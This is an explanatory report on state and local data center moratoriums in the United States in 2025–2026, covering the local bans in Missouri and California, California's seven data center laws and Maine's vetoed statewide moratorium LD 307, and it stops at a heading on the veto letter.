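# State data center moratoriums in the United States after the local bans of 2026

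## What data center moratoriums are and who can impose them

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt to approving or building new data centers, which house the computers that store data and run online services, including AI. In the United States, cities, counties and townships impose most moratoriums. They adopted hundreds in 2025 and 2026 while they wrote rules for a kind of building their zoning codes did not address. State governments then took up the idea. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor ordered one in July 2026, and lawmakers in several other states are preparing bills for the sessions that open in 2027.

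### The buildings and their size

Data centers carried online communication, shopping and banking long before demand for AI brought more than 1,000 pending proposals across the country, a Harvard researcher wrote in Fortune (2026). The German broadcaster DW puts the number of existing US sites at 4,600.

AI has made data centers larger. Training a large model uses tens of thousands of specialized chips at once, close enough together to work as a single machine, and answering users' requests afterwards takes many more. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of moratorium law and practice, describes single buildings of 250,000 square feet or more that draw up to 50 times as much power per square foot as a typical commercial building. Such a site may employ only 50 to 150 people once it is running. The industry calls the largest sites hyperscale data centers, though the threshold varies.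 Bommarito uses 100 megawatts, while New York's order uses 50.

One megawatt (one million watts) of continuous power would serve a little over 800 average American homes, each using roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. New York's 50-megawatt threshold would therefore serve about 42,000 homes. A project in Saline Township, Michigan, which the utility DTE Electric won approval to supply under a special contract, comes to 1,383 megawatts, enough for more than 1.1 million homes. Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, may reach 5,000 megawatts, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress*. These comparisons run somewhat high because size limits and project announcements usually refer to peak demand, the most a site could draw at one moment, and few sites draw that much all year.

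### Who decides what

Local governments and state agencies both issue permits for data centers. The developer needs land where local zoning allows data centers, and then several local permits. St. Charles, Missouri, froze its permits for data centers in August 2025. The resolution, in the City of St. Charles' *Special Session of the City Council* (2025), covered building, grading, floodplain, occupancy and conditional use permits, along with variances and site plan reviews. A state environmental agency issues permits for large uses of water and any air permits the backup diesel generators need. New York's order pauses certain state environmental permits.

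A state utility commission approves the electricity rates that a regulated utility may charge each class of customer. The utility has some control over when a data center can operate, since the data center needs a grid connection unless it generates its own power. AEP Ohio accepted no new requests for very large connections from 2023 to 2025, which did not require a city council vote.

The state legislature sits above all of these bodies and can change the powers of each. Bommarito explains that states hold the general power to protect public health, safety and welfare, and delegate part of it, including authority over land use, to local governments by statute. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a locality has only the powers that the state has granted expressly or by necessary implication. Under home rule, a city may act unless the state has forbidden it. Many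 states mix the two. In Michigan, for example, cities have broad home rule powers, while townships must rely on the state zoning act.

State law determines whether local governments can impose moratoriums. Bommarito finds 13 states with statutes that expressly allow them and two, Pennsylvania and Virginia, where local governments may not adopt them. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully stop taking applications. It took the slower route of requiring a special exception for data centers, which had previously been allowed by right. In Texas, Hood County commissioners rejected a proposed pause after a state senator wrote that the county lacked the authority and threatened legal action, according to News From The States' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026). West Virginia's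 legislature went further in 2025 and barred counties and cities from enforcing any of their own laws on data centers.

### What a developer may still do

Bommarito defines a moratorium as a temporary measure that is part of an active planning process and responds to a stated concern. A measure that lacks any of these features is a ban or an arbitrary freeze. Most moratoriums apply only to new applications. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian 2026), a University of Oslo study of local resistance, describes a typical case in Birmingham, Alabama. On March 3, 2026, the city council unanimously approved a 180-day pause on new applications for facilities of 20 megawatts or more. Developers could still apply to build smaller facilities. Two projects already in permitting, an expansion by DC Blox and an AI site by Nebius, could proceed under the old rules, so the vote did not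 help residents who wanted to stop them.

Other cities set similar limits on their moratoriums. Denver's did not affect about 50 operating data centers or construction that already had permits, including a contested CoreSite project, News From The States reported. Mattoon, Illinois, still takes applications for data centers of up to 21,780 square feet (half an acre), according to the city's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium*. But Bommarito read 348 moratorium texts, including some for solar farms or battery storage, and found that 59% never define the use they restrict and 77% contain no exemptions.

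A ban has no end date and lasts until someone repeals it. St. Charles, a city near St. Louis, went from a pause to a ban in nine months. In 2025 a developer proposed Project Cumulus, a data center of about $1 billion near the city's well field. Residents objected to the secrecy around the project and to the risk of contaminated water, KCUR (2025) reported, and the developer withdrew its application days before the council acted. The city's zoning code treated data centers as warehouses, and in a special session on August 22, 2025, the council still voted unanimously to accept no data center applications for one year. On May 19, 2026, it voted 7–1 to remove data centers from the code's permitted uses, according to *Floodplain Win*, by the campaign group GRHA. Developers can still build outside the city limits. Ordinary businesses can probably keep server rooms, since the city staff's draft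 covered only sites used primarily for data processing.

Peculiar, Missouri, adopted a 100-day pause on data centers in August 2024, according to Moratorium Nation's *Missouri Moratoria* (2026), and removed data centers from its zoning code that October. St. Charles, on the other side of the state, was also early but acted after Peculiar, though St. Louis Magazine's *St. Charles data center fight draws St. Louis' attention* called it the first US city to ban data centers.

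A large-load tariff sets separate prices and contract terms for very large electricity users, and is meant to keep the cost of serving them off other customers' bills. Unlike a moratorium, it does not block construction. Michigan's utility commission approved one for Consumers Energy that applies above 100 megawatts. Under it, a developer may build as large as zoning and the grid allow, but must sign a 15-year contract, pay for at least 80% of its billing demand even if it uses less, post collateral, and pay a fee to leave early.

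### Counting the local measures

Nobody keeps an official register of local moratoriums, and the private counts differ by a factor of eight, largely because they count different things. Bommarito's inventory includes moratoriums on solar, wind and battery storage, though about 207 of its 222 entries mention data centers. The National League of Cities, an association of city governments, includes failed attempts, and its list is far from complete, as *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (Route Fifty, 2026) explains. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) relayed a midyear total that matches the headline of The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*. GatherGov, a company that monitors the meetings of more than 9,000 local governments, published its own tally in *Data Center Moratorium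 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026). The San Diego television station KGTV gave another figure in *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

| Date | Count given by | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Bommarito | Moratoriums on data centers and energy projects, adopted or pending | 222 |
| June 2026 | Chang | Data center bans and moratoriums since 2023 | More than 300 |
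| August 2026 | National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | Local governments that at least attempted a moratorium or ban | At least 76 |
| September 10, 2026 | GatherGov, in Adhikari | Jurisdictions with a pause, from meeting records | 632 |
| October 7, 2026 | KGTV | Towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban | Nearly 500 |
| End of October 2026 | Miklian | Data center restrictions adopted since January 2017 | 603, in 445 counties |

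Miklian's figure is the most useful of these because the method is public. Miklian took an updated version of Bommarito's data, kept only the records that name data centers, and dropped those still pending. Of the 603 restrictions, 534 date from 2026, 58 from 2025 and 11 from earlier years. The systematic search behind the data ran only from May to July 2026, so the count may miss some restrictions from the autumn, and 234 of the records were still flagged for source checks.

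Nearly all of these measures are pauses. The National League of Cities found only three permanent bans by August, in St. Charles, in Marshall County, Indiana, and in Monterey Park, California. Pauses are usually set for six months or one year, and the median among the texts that give a number is 365 days. News From The States reported in May that Huron County, Michigan, chose three years. The actual length can differ greatly from the stated one. DeKalb County, Georgia, began with 100 days in July 2025 and has extended its pause several times, while Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause in under five weeks because its new zoning district was ready. Some moratoriums are interim zoning ordinances, which require the same notice and hearings as any zoning change. Others rely on the general power to protect public welfare, which involves less procedure but makes them harder to defend in court.

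The spread of local moratoriums had not slowed by November 2026. Six days after the midterm elections, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 30, 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Miklian found 42 local ballot questions about data centers in those elections, and the restrictive side won all of them with at least 60% of the vote. Most of the places that held these votes had backed Donald Trump in 2024.

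How much construction these restrictions have prevented is less clear. Miklian compared projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with other projects. By October 2026, construction had started on 18 of the 110 projects in counties that adopted restrictions (16%) and 370 of the 788 others (47%). However, most of the 110 were announced in 2026 and had had little time to start construction. Among projects of similar size announced in the same month, the gap shrinks to about 8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. More than half of the counties with a restriction, 256 of 445, had no recorded project to stop.

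Dollar totals need even more care, because the most familiar one is out of date. News stories and law firms often repeat that local opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects, and McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) presents that figure as current in August 2026. It comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, whose research ended in March 2025, before most of the moratoriums existed. The same group counted $156 billion for 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and about $130 billion for January to March 2026 alone (*Q1 2026*, 2026).

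Even the newer totals measure disruption more than prevention. Only $18 billion of the original $64 billion was "blocked", and $14 billion of that was one Arizona project, which the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby. Data Center Watch also warns that financing, power supply and market conditions contribute to delays, so the whole sum cannot be attributed to local opposition.

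### Public opinion

The most cited evidence of public opinion is a March 2026 Gallup poll, which some outlets wrongly credit to the Pew Research Center. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reports the results of telephone interviews with 1,000 adults between March 2 and 18, with a margin of error of 4 points. Respondents were asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Seventy-one percent were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. Gallup had copied the wording from its question about nuclear plants, which 53% opposed in the same survey. Majorities of both parties opposed data centers, but strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%).

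Estimates of local opposition vary between surveys. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that also ended in March found 49% opposed to new data centers in their area, far below Gallup's figure. Gallup did not read out a neutral option, which may explain part of the difference. Annenberg's figure rose to 61% in June and July, so the rise in opposition is clearer than its exact level. Both surveys asked about people's own area, so neither shows that Americans want no data centers anywhere.

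### Why opponents turned to the state

A city's pause covers only land inside the city, and a site elsewhere in the same county falls under another government's rules. The Arizona developer found a new location in three months. When Lansing, Michigan, adopted a 182-day pause in July 2026, some residents who wanted the investment complained that it would push developers to other cities, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). That prospect also gives data center opponents in neighboring towns a reason to want a statewide rule.

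Some towns copied their neighbors' moratoriums. Waterloo, Iowa, paused data centers seven weeks after Linn County did. But copying takes time, and local moratoriums cannot settle electricity and water issues that extend beyond a town's borders. A utility can spread the cost of new power plants and lines over its whole service area, at prices the state commission approves, so a town that turns a data center away may still help pay for the plants and lines that serve one nearby. Rivers and aquifers also cross county lines. Local governments in Virginia and Pennsylvania may not adopt moratoriums, so anyone who wants one there has to ask the state.

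Legislatures were slower to act than councils. In March 2026 MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found that no statewide moratorium bill had passed its first chamber. It explains that council members hear directly and persistently from constituents about these projects, while legislators must also weigh tax revenue and development across the state. Some lawmakers preferred to strengthen local governments, with bills that allow or require them to zone for data centers (Bernard 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*). Those who wanted a statewide pause had to choose which permits to hold back. A Georgia bill listed by the Rockefeller Institute (2026) would have forbidden local governments to permit data centers until December 2028, whereas New York's governor held back permits that the state itself issues.

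## Monterey Park and the California city bans

Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people just east of Los Angeles, banned data centers by public vote on June 2, 2026. It appears to be the first place in the United States to do so. The city councils of Coachella and Perris passed bans later in the year, and other California cities adopted short moratoriums. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws on data centers, most of them about power and water. None of the laws pauses construction, and more cities acted in the following weeks.

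### The project on Saturn Avenue

The dispute began when the investment firm HMC StratCap planned a data center at 1977 Saturn Avenue, the site of an empty office building. A Los Angeles Times story, which Governing ran as *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*, gives its size as 247,000 square feet, while Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* gives roughly 218,400. Project documents put peak demand at about 50 megawatts, which is New York's threshold. They also estimated that the city would collect about $5 million a year in tax, or roughly $80 per resident.

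The project was far smaller than the campuses planned in Michigan and Louisiana, but it would have used three times as much electricity as the whole city, and the nearest home was less than 500 feet away. Residents expected noise, air pollution and higher electricity rates. The regional group San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action and neighborhood groups such as No Data Center Monterey Park organized the opposition, which grew through 2024 and 2025.

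Monterey Park first adopted a moratorium in late January 2026, according to Bisnow's *SoCal City Decisively Passes First-In-Nation Data Center Ban*. On March 4 the council voted unanimously to put a permanent ban, Measure NDC, on the June ballot. HMC StratCap then withdrew its application and said it would stay out of the ballot campaign. The Los Angeles Times dates the withdrawal to March, and Bisnow dates it to April. Nobody mounted a formal campaign against the measure. Before the June vote, the council also banned data centers by ordinance.

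By June, no project remained and the city already prohibited data centers, but the campaigners wanted a ban that a future council could not repeal. Amy Wong, a co-founder of San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, said the measure would stay in force even if developers spent money to elect candidates who favored data centers.

Official Los Angeles County results showed 10,321 votes for the ban and 1,362 against, or 88.3% in favor, up from 86% in early counts. Monterey Park's ban was new in that it was decided by public vote. Bisnow called it the nation's first permanent citywide ban, but the councils of Peculiar and St. Charles, Missouri, had already removed data centers from their zoning codes.

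The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, said the vote signaled that the area was "closed for business" and would send jobs and tax revenue to neighboring areas or other states. Governing reports that the nearby cities of Industry, Vernon, Commerce and Santa Fe Springs were moving to offer fast permits and tax incentives to data centers and other industry. The City of Industry has around 300 permanent residents and borders 16 other cities and unincorporated communities, whose residents cannot vote there. Wong's group has since turned to fighting proposals in the City of Industry.

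### How a ban or a pause can end

Measure NDC amends Monterey Park's general plan, the long-term land use policy that California requires every city to have. Zoning generally has to agree with the general plan, so the city council cannot get around the measure by rezoning a single site. Under the measure, the ban stays in force until voters reverse it, though a developer could still challenge it in court.

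When a council passes a ban by ordinance, a later council can repeal it by majority vote, so the ban may not last if the city's politics change.

Most of the California moratoriums are urgency ordinances. State planning law lets a council adopt one immediately, without the usual notice and hearing, if four-fifths of its members agree. The ordinance expires after 45 days unless the council extends it, and it can last no more than two years in total. Palm Springs adopted an urgency ordinance on August 26 (Rode, 2026, *Palm Springs joins other valley cities in temporary ban on data centers*). The city may not accept, process or approve data center applications while it considers longer-term rules as part of a zoning code revision. Without an extension, the moratorium would have ended around October 10.

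### The spread to other cities

By the time Monterey Park voted, the San Gabriel Valley cities of Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park had adopted temporary moratoriums, and neighboring Alhambra had banned data centers when it updated its zoning code. Alhambra then put its own measure on the November ballot. In that election, the side favoring restrictions won every local data center question that Miklian found.

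The next California ban to draw wide coverage came in Coachella, a desert city about 120 miles to the east, where residents had confronted city officials and project representatives in May over water, noise and climate. LAist's *Newsom vetoed a data center water bill last year* mentions no ban between Monterey Park's vote in June and Coachella's in August. Coachella's council passed its ordinance on August 26, the day Palm Springs adopted its pause. The ban has some exemptions and was to take effect 30 days later, according to *Coachella City Council passes permanent ban on data centers* (Reyes, 2026).

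Perris, in the same county, followed on October 13 with a unanimous council vote. *Perris Becomes Second City To Ban Data Centers In Riverside County* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that the ban has no minimum size and covers any building, or dedicated space within a building, that houses computer systems or servers to store or process data. It explicitly includes hyperscale sites and edge data centers, small facilities placed near their users to reduce delays. It exempts telephone switching facilities, antennas, computer rooms in homes, and ordinary server rooms attached to a permitted office. A server room in a hospital or a warehouse does not clearly fit any of these exemptions, so the city may have to decide whether the ban applies.

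The planning commission had unanimously recommended the ban. It found that investment, property tax and jobs would not outweigh the harm from any data center, and the city's principal planner said a ban would set a clear policy before developers made major investments. Fifteen speakers told the council they supported the ban, and many hoped other communities would follow, Ramirez reports. Some residents also brought up the Southern California fairgrounds, where Global Stack is exploring a data center about the size of a shipping container to support emergency services. The mayor replied that the state owns the fairgrounds and the city has no authority there.

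In the San Francisco Bay Area, Oakley, Gilroy and Richmond had adopted moratoriums by September 21. Oakland's council unanimously approved a 45-day pause in the first half of October, and San Francisco approved a similar one that month. Los Angeles County supervisors postponed a vote on permanently banning large data centers on land outside city limits after receiving overwhelming public comment. The city of Santa Clara considered a moratorium but instead moved ahead with stricter rules on water and air pollution.

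These cases come from a story by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *California Cities Pull the Plug on Data Centers* (2026). The story cites a count by Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group whose California director supports pauses. The group counted at least 26 California measures since June, including resolutions, moratoriums and bans, some of which were only proposed.

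California is also a less active market than its number of data centers suggests. It has about 300, the third most of any state, but developers plan fewer and smaller new ones there than in Virginia or Texas because of high electricity rates, expensive land and regulation. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center analysis that found 54 in the pipeline. A California city that bans data centers often gives up a possible future project rather than one ready to build.

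### The bills that failed in 2025

State legislators had tried to regulate data centers a year earlier, with little result. Of the four bills that Mayer Brown's *Efforts to Regulate California Data Centers Falter* (2025) reviews, only Senate Bill (SB) 57 became law. It called for a large-load tariff for data centers until a committee replaced that requirement with permission for the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's investor-owned utilities, to study the problem. The commission already had that power. The study is due by January 1, 2027. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, still favored signing the bill but said data center lobbyists had "successfully gutted" it, according to LAist's *California lawmakers wanted to get tough on data centers. Here's what survived*.

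Assembly Bill (AB) 222, which would have made data centers report their energy use, stalled in a Senate committee. Senate Bill (SB) 58, which would have created a partial tax exemption tied to investment in renewable energy, failed in another. AB 93 reached the governor. It would have required operators to give their water supplier an estimate of their water use before obtaining a business license, and annual reports afterwards. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, writing that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" without understanding their full effect on businesses and consumers.

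AB 93 was a modest bill by then. The reports would have gone to water suppliers, and the bill did not specify whether the public could see them. Some California water agencies already refuse to release such figures, citing a court decision from about a decade ago.

### The seven laws of 2026

Public opinion in the state had turned against data centers by the time legislators tried again. In a July 2026 poll by the Public Policy Institute of California, nearly three-quarters of respondents opposed an AI data center in their community. KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development* reports that Newsom promised his administration would be "leaning in" on regulation. On August 28, lawmakers announced a compromise they had negotiated with him on the two main electricity bills. The legislature finished passing the package on August 31, the last day of its session, and Newsom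 signed all seven bills on September 21.

| Law | Author | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 886 | Padilla and McNerney | Special electricity rates for data centers, which must pay for the grid upgrades they cause |
| AB 2383 | Zbur | Companion to SB 886, with rules on paying for new power generation |
| SB 1168 | McNerney | Further protection of other customers from rate increases caused by data centers |
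| AB 2469 | Papan | No local approval until the developer discloses its water plans and covers the cost of new water infrastructure |
| AB 2619 | Papan | Reports on water sources and use when an operator obtains or renews a business license or permit |
| AB 1577 | Bauer-Kahan | Reports on energy, water and other operations |
| SB 887 | Padilla | No blanket exemptions from environmental review, and faster court review for projects that meet state standards |

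Several of these laws revive bills from 2025. SB 886 restores the separate rates cut from SB 57, and AB 2619 is almost identical to the water bill that Newsom vetoed. AB 1577 partly overlaps with AB 222. Under the version Mayer Brown (2026) described in April, before the final amendments, operators would report monthly to the California Energy Commission on energy and water use, fuel burned in on-site generators, noise and other measures. Local agencies would receive the same data when a developer applied for permits.

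The electricity laws are likely to have the largest financial effect. They create a large-load tariff like Michigan's, but written for data centers. The utilities commission must set rates that make a data center pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect it and the generation needed to serve it. Data centers will also pay a larger share of wildfire prevention and liability costs, according to Senator Steve Padilla's *Nation-Leading Data Center Regulations Head to Governor's Desk*.

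According to the law firm Pillsbury, the tariffs should protect other customers if a utility builds lines and buys power for a data center that then opens late, uses less than forecast or closes early. Minimum payments, deposits and exit charges would leave the developer with those costs. Developers must also disclose whether they have applied to connect the same data center elsewhere, since utilities may otherwise plan for demand that never arrives. AB 2383 reduces what a data center owes for new generation if the data center has its own zero-emission power on site.

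The commission has yet to settle the size thresholds and exemptions that will determine how many data centers pay these rates. It does not set rates for city-owned utilities. One of these, Silicon Valley Power in Santa Clara, sells 60% of its electricity to data centers and has raised its rates by 5% to pay for the infrastructure they need.

SB 887 stops data centers from using the category exemptions in the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. These exemptions cover types of projects that usually do little harm. In return, a data center project can qualify for faster handling of lawsuits against it. Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026) reports that, to qualify, the developer must show that the project will not shift costs to ratepayers and that it meets state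 standards for energy, water and fuel.

AB 2469 comes closest to a moratorium because, under certain conditions, it bars local governments from approving a new or expanded data center. The developer can usually lift the prohibition by disclosing its water plans and agreeing to pay for any new pipes, treatment or storage. GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026), a summary last checked the day after the signing, also lists a prohibition on building in certain groundwater basins. A developer could not lift such a prohibition by disclosing plans or agreeing to pay, but news accounts of the law do not mention it.

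### Objections from industry and local governments

Industry groups objected throughout that the bills singled out data centers. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition told CalMatters that water reporting should also apply to similar commercial and industrial users, to give "a holistic view of water demands." A water agency needs to know about every large user, and a bottling plant can also strain a small system. That is a reason to extend the reports to other industries, not to exempt data centers. A study led by Iris Stewart-Frey, an environmental scientist at Santa Clara University, found that data center developers rarely disclose their water use.

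The coalition made the same argument about electricity. California already had a precedent for a rule covering all large customers. In August 2025, the utility PG&E began requiring new large projects of any kind to pay the initial cost of their transmission lines, and about two-thirds of those projects were data centers. The coalition also called the clean power standards in an earlier version of SB 887 "not attainable," according to Canary Media's *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback*. If that is also true of the standards in the final law, developers will lose the exemptions and gain nothing from the faster court process.

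The League of California Cities and two county associations opposed AB 2469 for a different reason. They wrote in July that it "undermines local governments' ability to protect and represent their communities" through their own permit procedures. Under the law, a city that wants a data center cannot approve it if the developer's water filings are incomplete. Santa Clara Valley Water District, a wholesaler in an area with many data centers, supported both water bills because the figures would help local agencies plan.

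### Why the local bans continued

Timing is part of the explanation, because California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year and the utilities commission still has to write the new rates. When Oakland, San Francisco and Perris voted in October, residents had seen no benefit from any of the seven laws. The autumn measures therefore cannot show whether the laws will eventually reduce opposition.

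Disclosure also leaves cities to evaluate the information they receive. Michael Kiparsky, who directs a water institute at the University of California, Berkeley, called the two water bills "necessary, but not sufficient," LAist reports. He expects small communities to struggle with the data because they have few staff. An earlier version of AB 2619 would have had state agencies write guidance for them, at an estimated $2 million in the first year and $1 million a year afterwards, but legislators cut that provision. Without that help, a small city would spend less on a ban than on evaluating each proposal.

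Many of the objections did not stem from a lack of information. Monterey Park residents knew how much power the project would use and how close it would be to their homes, and those facts strengthened their opposition. In Perris, the planning commission rejected data centers as a category, so more accurate water estimates from one developer would have made little difference. The new electricity rates address a common complaint about bills, but not objections to having a data center near homes.

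Doug Kelly, who heads the industry-aligned American Edge Project, argues that cities harm themselves with blanket bans because they lose "all your negotiating power." His group proposes agreements in which developers promise to protect ratepayers and local resources and to share their plans early. The argument has some force where a developer is ready to build and can offer a city something in return. It is weaker in a city like Perris, which had no major proposal to negotiate over and could repeal its ordinance if it received a good one. Monterey Park gave up more flexibility because its council would need another public vote to accept even an offer it liked.

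In October, some campaigners pointed to New York's one-year pause as a model for California, Lost Coast Outpost reports. By December 2, organizers were looking to the legislature for a statewide moratorium, according to Lansing's *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (2026).

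## Maine: a statewide moratorium passed and vetoed

On April 14, 2026, Maine's legislature became the first in the United States to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centers. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, LD 307, ten days later. She agreed that the state should have a moratorium, but legislators had refused to add the exemption she wanted for a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The bill's supporters then failed to override the veto.

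### What the bill would have halted

LD 307 began in January 2025 as a placeholder with a general title about energy and technology. The legislature's energy committee supplied the substance in March 2026. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred every municipality, state agency and quasi-independent state body from accepting applications for data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more, or issuing any permit, certificate or other approval to develop, build or operate one. The prohibition would have expired on November 1, 2027.

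The bill would still have allowed data centers smaller than 20 megawatts, which is enough power for nearly 17,000 average homes. It did not explain how to measure a site's load. A rival version from the same committee counted all the electricity a data center used, or expected to use, on adjoining parcels under common control. Without that language, a developer might have argued that two 15-megawatt buildings on one property were separate data centers.

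The bill made no exception for projects under way. It did not revoke existing permits, but a developer who still needed even one approval would have had to wait. That would have affected planned data centers in Jay and Sanford. It could also have limited a smaller project at the former Loring Air Force Base in northern Maine, according to The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. LiquidCool Solutions, a Minnesota technology company, had an agreement there for 24 megawatts, in addition to 2 megawatts already available in the building.

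The moratorium would have lasted about 15 months, not the 18 reported in the Maine County Commissioners Association's *Maine Legislative Update* (2026), because ordinary laws from the 2026 session did not take effect until July 29. Towns and agencies could have continued to issue permits before that date.

During the halt, a Maine Data Center Coordination Council would have studied what rules the state needed. The energy commissioner would have chaired it, with 13 other members from state agencies, local government, utilities, the Wabanaki Alliance (which represents tribal nations), an environmental group and a labor organization. Their tasks would have included forecasting electricity demand, finding ways to protect ratepayers, advising towns on agreements with developers, and examining developers' use of nondisclosure agreements. The council's report would have been due on February 1, 2027,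 nine months before the halt expired, so legislators could have enacted its recommendations in the 2027 session.

### Why Maine acted early

Maine had only nine data centers, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, and none of them was large. Representative Melanie Sachs, the Freeport Democrat who sponsored LD 307, saw this as a reason to act. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that she wanted to avoid the experience of states where the industry had grown faster than policy. A pause also has fewer drawbacks for a state when few projects are waiting for permits.

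Local disputes over data centers had already begun. Wiscasset voted in November 2025 to pause its discussions about a data center. In Lewiston, a proposal for a $300 million AI data center became public on December 11, and residents organized over a weekend to oppose it. The city council, which had at first supported it, rejected it unanimously on December 16, according to Route Fifty's *As data centers look to rural New England, Maine considers a moratorium* (2026). The Jay and Sanford proposals drew attention while the legislature considered LD 307.

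The governor's AI task force had raised the subject in its final report in October 2025. The Maine Department of Energy Resources, which took part in the task force, told the legislature that the group had not examined energy in depth but had identified questions for further study, including how to plan for new power generation and transmission lines, how to protect ratepayers, and where data centers should go. Sachs described the recommendation more strongly, as explicit advice that Maine develop a plan for responding to data center proposals. Neither description includes a moratorium, so the task force's work supported the council in LD 307 more directly than it supported the halt.

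Opponents saw Maine's small market as a reason to reject the bill. Representative Steven Foster, a Republican, said environmental and local rules already covered data centers and that Maine would not see any as large as those in other states. Senator Matt Harrington, also a Republican, argued that developers would build in states that burn more coal, and Maine would still receive the pollution. *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature* (Budion, 2026) reports both arguments. Harrington's argument has some merit on emissions, since pollution crosses state lines, but it does not address the effects on Maine's own grid and water.

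Senator Nicole Grohoski, a Democrat, replied that a pause might help the industry. She said that without state rules they trusted, residents would keep stopping projects town by town.

### The paper mill in Jay

Jay is a town about 60 miles north of Portland. Its Androscoggin Mill had a boiler explosion in 2020 and closed in 2023, eliminating hundreds of jobs. At the time, the mill made up an estimated 22% of the town's tax base, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* from the Maine Governor's Office. The site's owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, proposed putting a data center in the existing industrial buildings.

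Mills expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, while the developer estimated up to 1,000 and 150. One hundred permanent jobs would be typical for a large data center, but they would replace only some of the jobs the mill had provided, and each would require $5.5 million of investment. The property tax might matter more for the town's budget.

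The site also had a grid connection, and the data center would take over the mill's agreement with the utility Central Maine Power for 82 megawatts, four times the limit in LD 307. Tony McDonald, a principal in JGT2, said the utility estimated that the grid could deliver up to 200 megawatts there without improvements. He said the data center would pay for any improvements it later needed. The developers also planned to use far less water than the mill had, demolish a gas-fired power plant on the site and build a solar field, according to *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban* (Budion, 2026).

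These features reduced the risk that other customers would pay for new power lines. They did less to address the price of electricity, because a data center drawing 82 megawatts would add to regional demand even if the lines already existed.

McDonald told the town's select board on March 24 that "the moratorium would kill this project," according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce wrote to Mills in support of an exemption. Emails later showed that a developer had solicited local letters to give Mills "cover" for a veto (O'Connor, 2026, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*). The officials may well have meant what they wrote, but letters requested for that purpose are weaker evidence of local opinion than a public vote.

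### The exemption that failed

The rival committee version, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, kept the 20-megawatt limit and the end date but let developers ask the Public Utilities Commission for an exemption. It did not name Jay. To qualify, a developer would have needed control of the site and a confirmed power supply before the law took effect, and would have had to show the commission that it could promptly sign a construction contract and commit the money.

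The commission would then have had to determine that the project would not materially raise grid costs for ratepayers, harm local water supplies, or raise costs for natural gas customers. It could have attached conditions. The commission estimated that it would need about $200,000 for consultants to run the process.

Such a process would have partly addressed Sachs's later complaint that the Jay developers had not proved their claims, since they would have had to present evidence in a formal proceeding. But the criteria did not include jobs, the main benefit Mills cited. Other developers could also have secured sites and power before the July 29 deadline and sought exemptions.

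Sachs herself introduced an exemption amendment on the House floor on April 6. According to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"*, it would have required the commission to apply additional review criteria to projects seeking an exemption. The House rejected the amendment by 115 votes to 29. The bill received 82 votes that day, so at least 33 members who voted against the amendment did not vote for the moratorium. Some of them may have found the criteria too strict, or expected that Mills would be more likely to veto a bill without an exemption.

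LegiScan's *ME LD307* lists the recorded votes. The bill needed a second round of enactment votes on April 14 because legislators had changed how the state would pay for the council's $95,000 budget.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | House | Accept the version without an exemption | 80 | 62 |
| April 6 | House | Add an exemption process | 29 | 115 |
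| April 8 | House | Enact the bill | 83 | 66 |
| April 8 | Senate | Accept the version without an exemption | 21 | 14 |
| April 14 | House | Enact the amended bill | 79 | 62 |
| April 14 | Senate | Enact the amended bill | 21 | 13 |
| April 29 | House | Override the veto | 72 | 65 |

### The veto letter and the sponsor's reply

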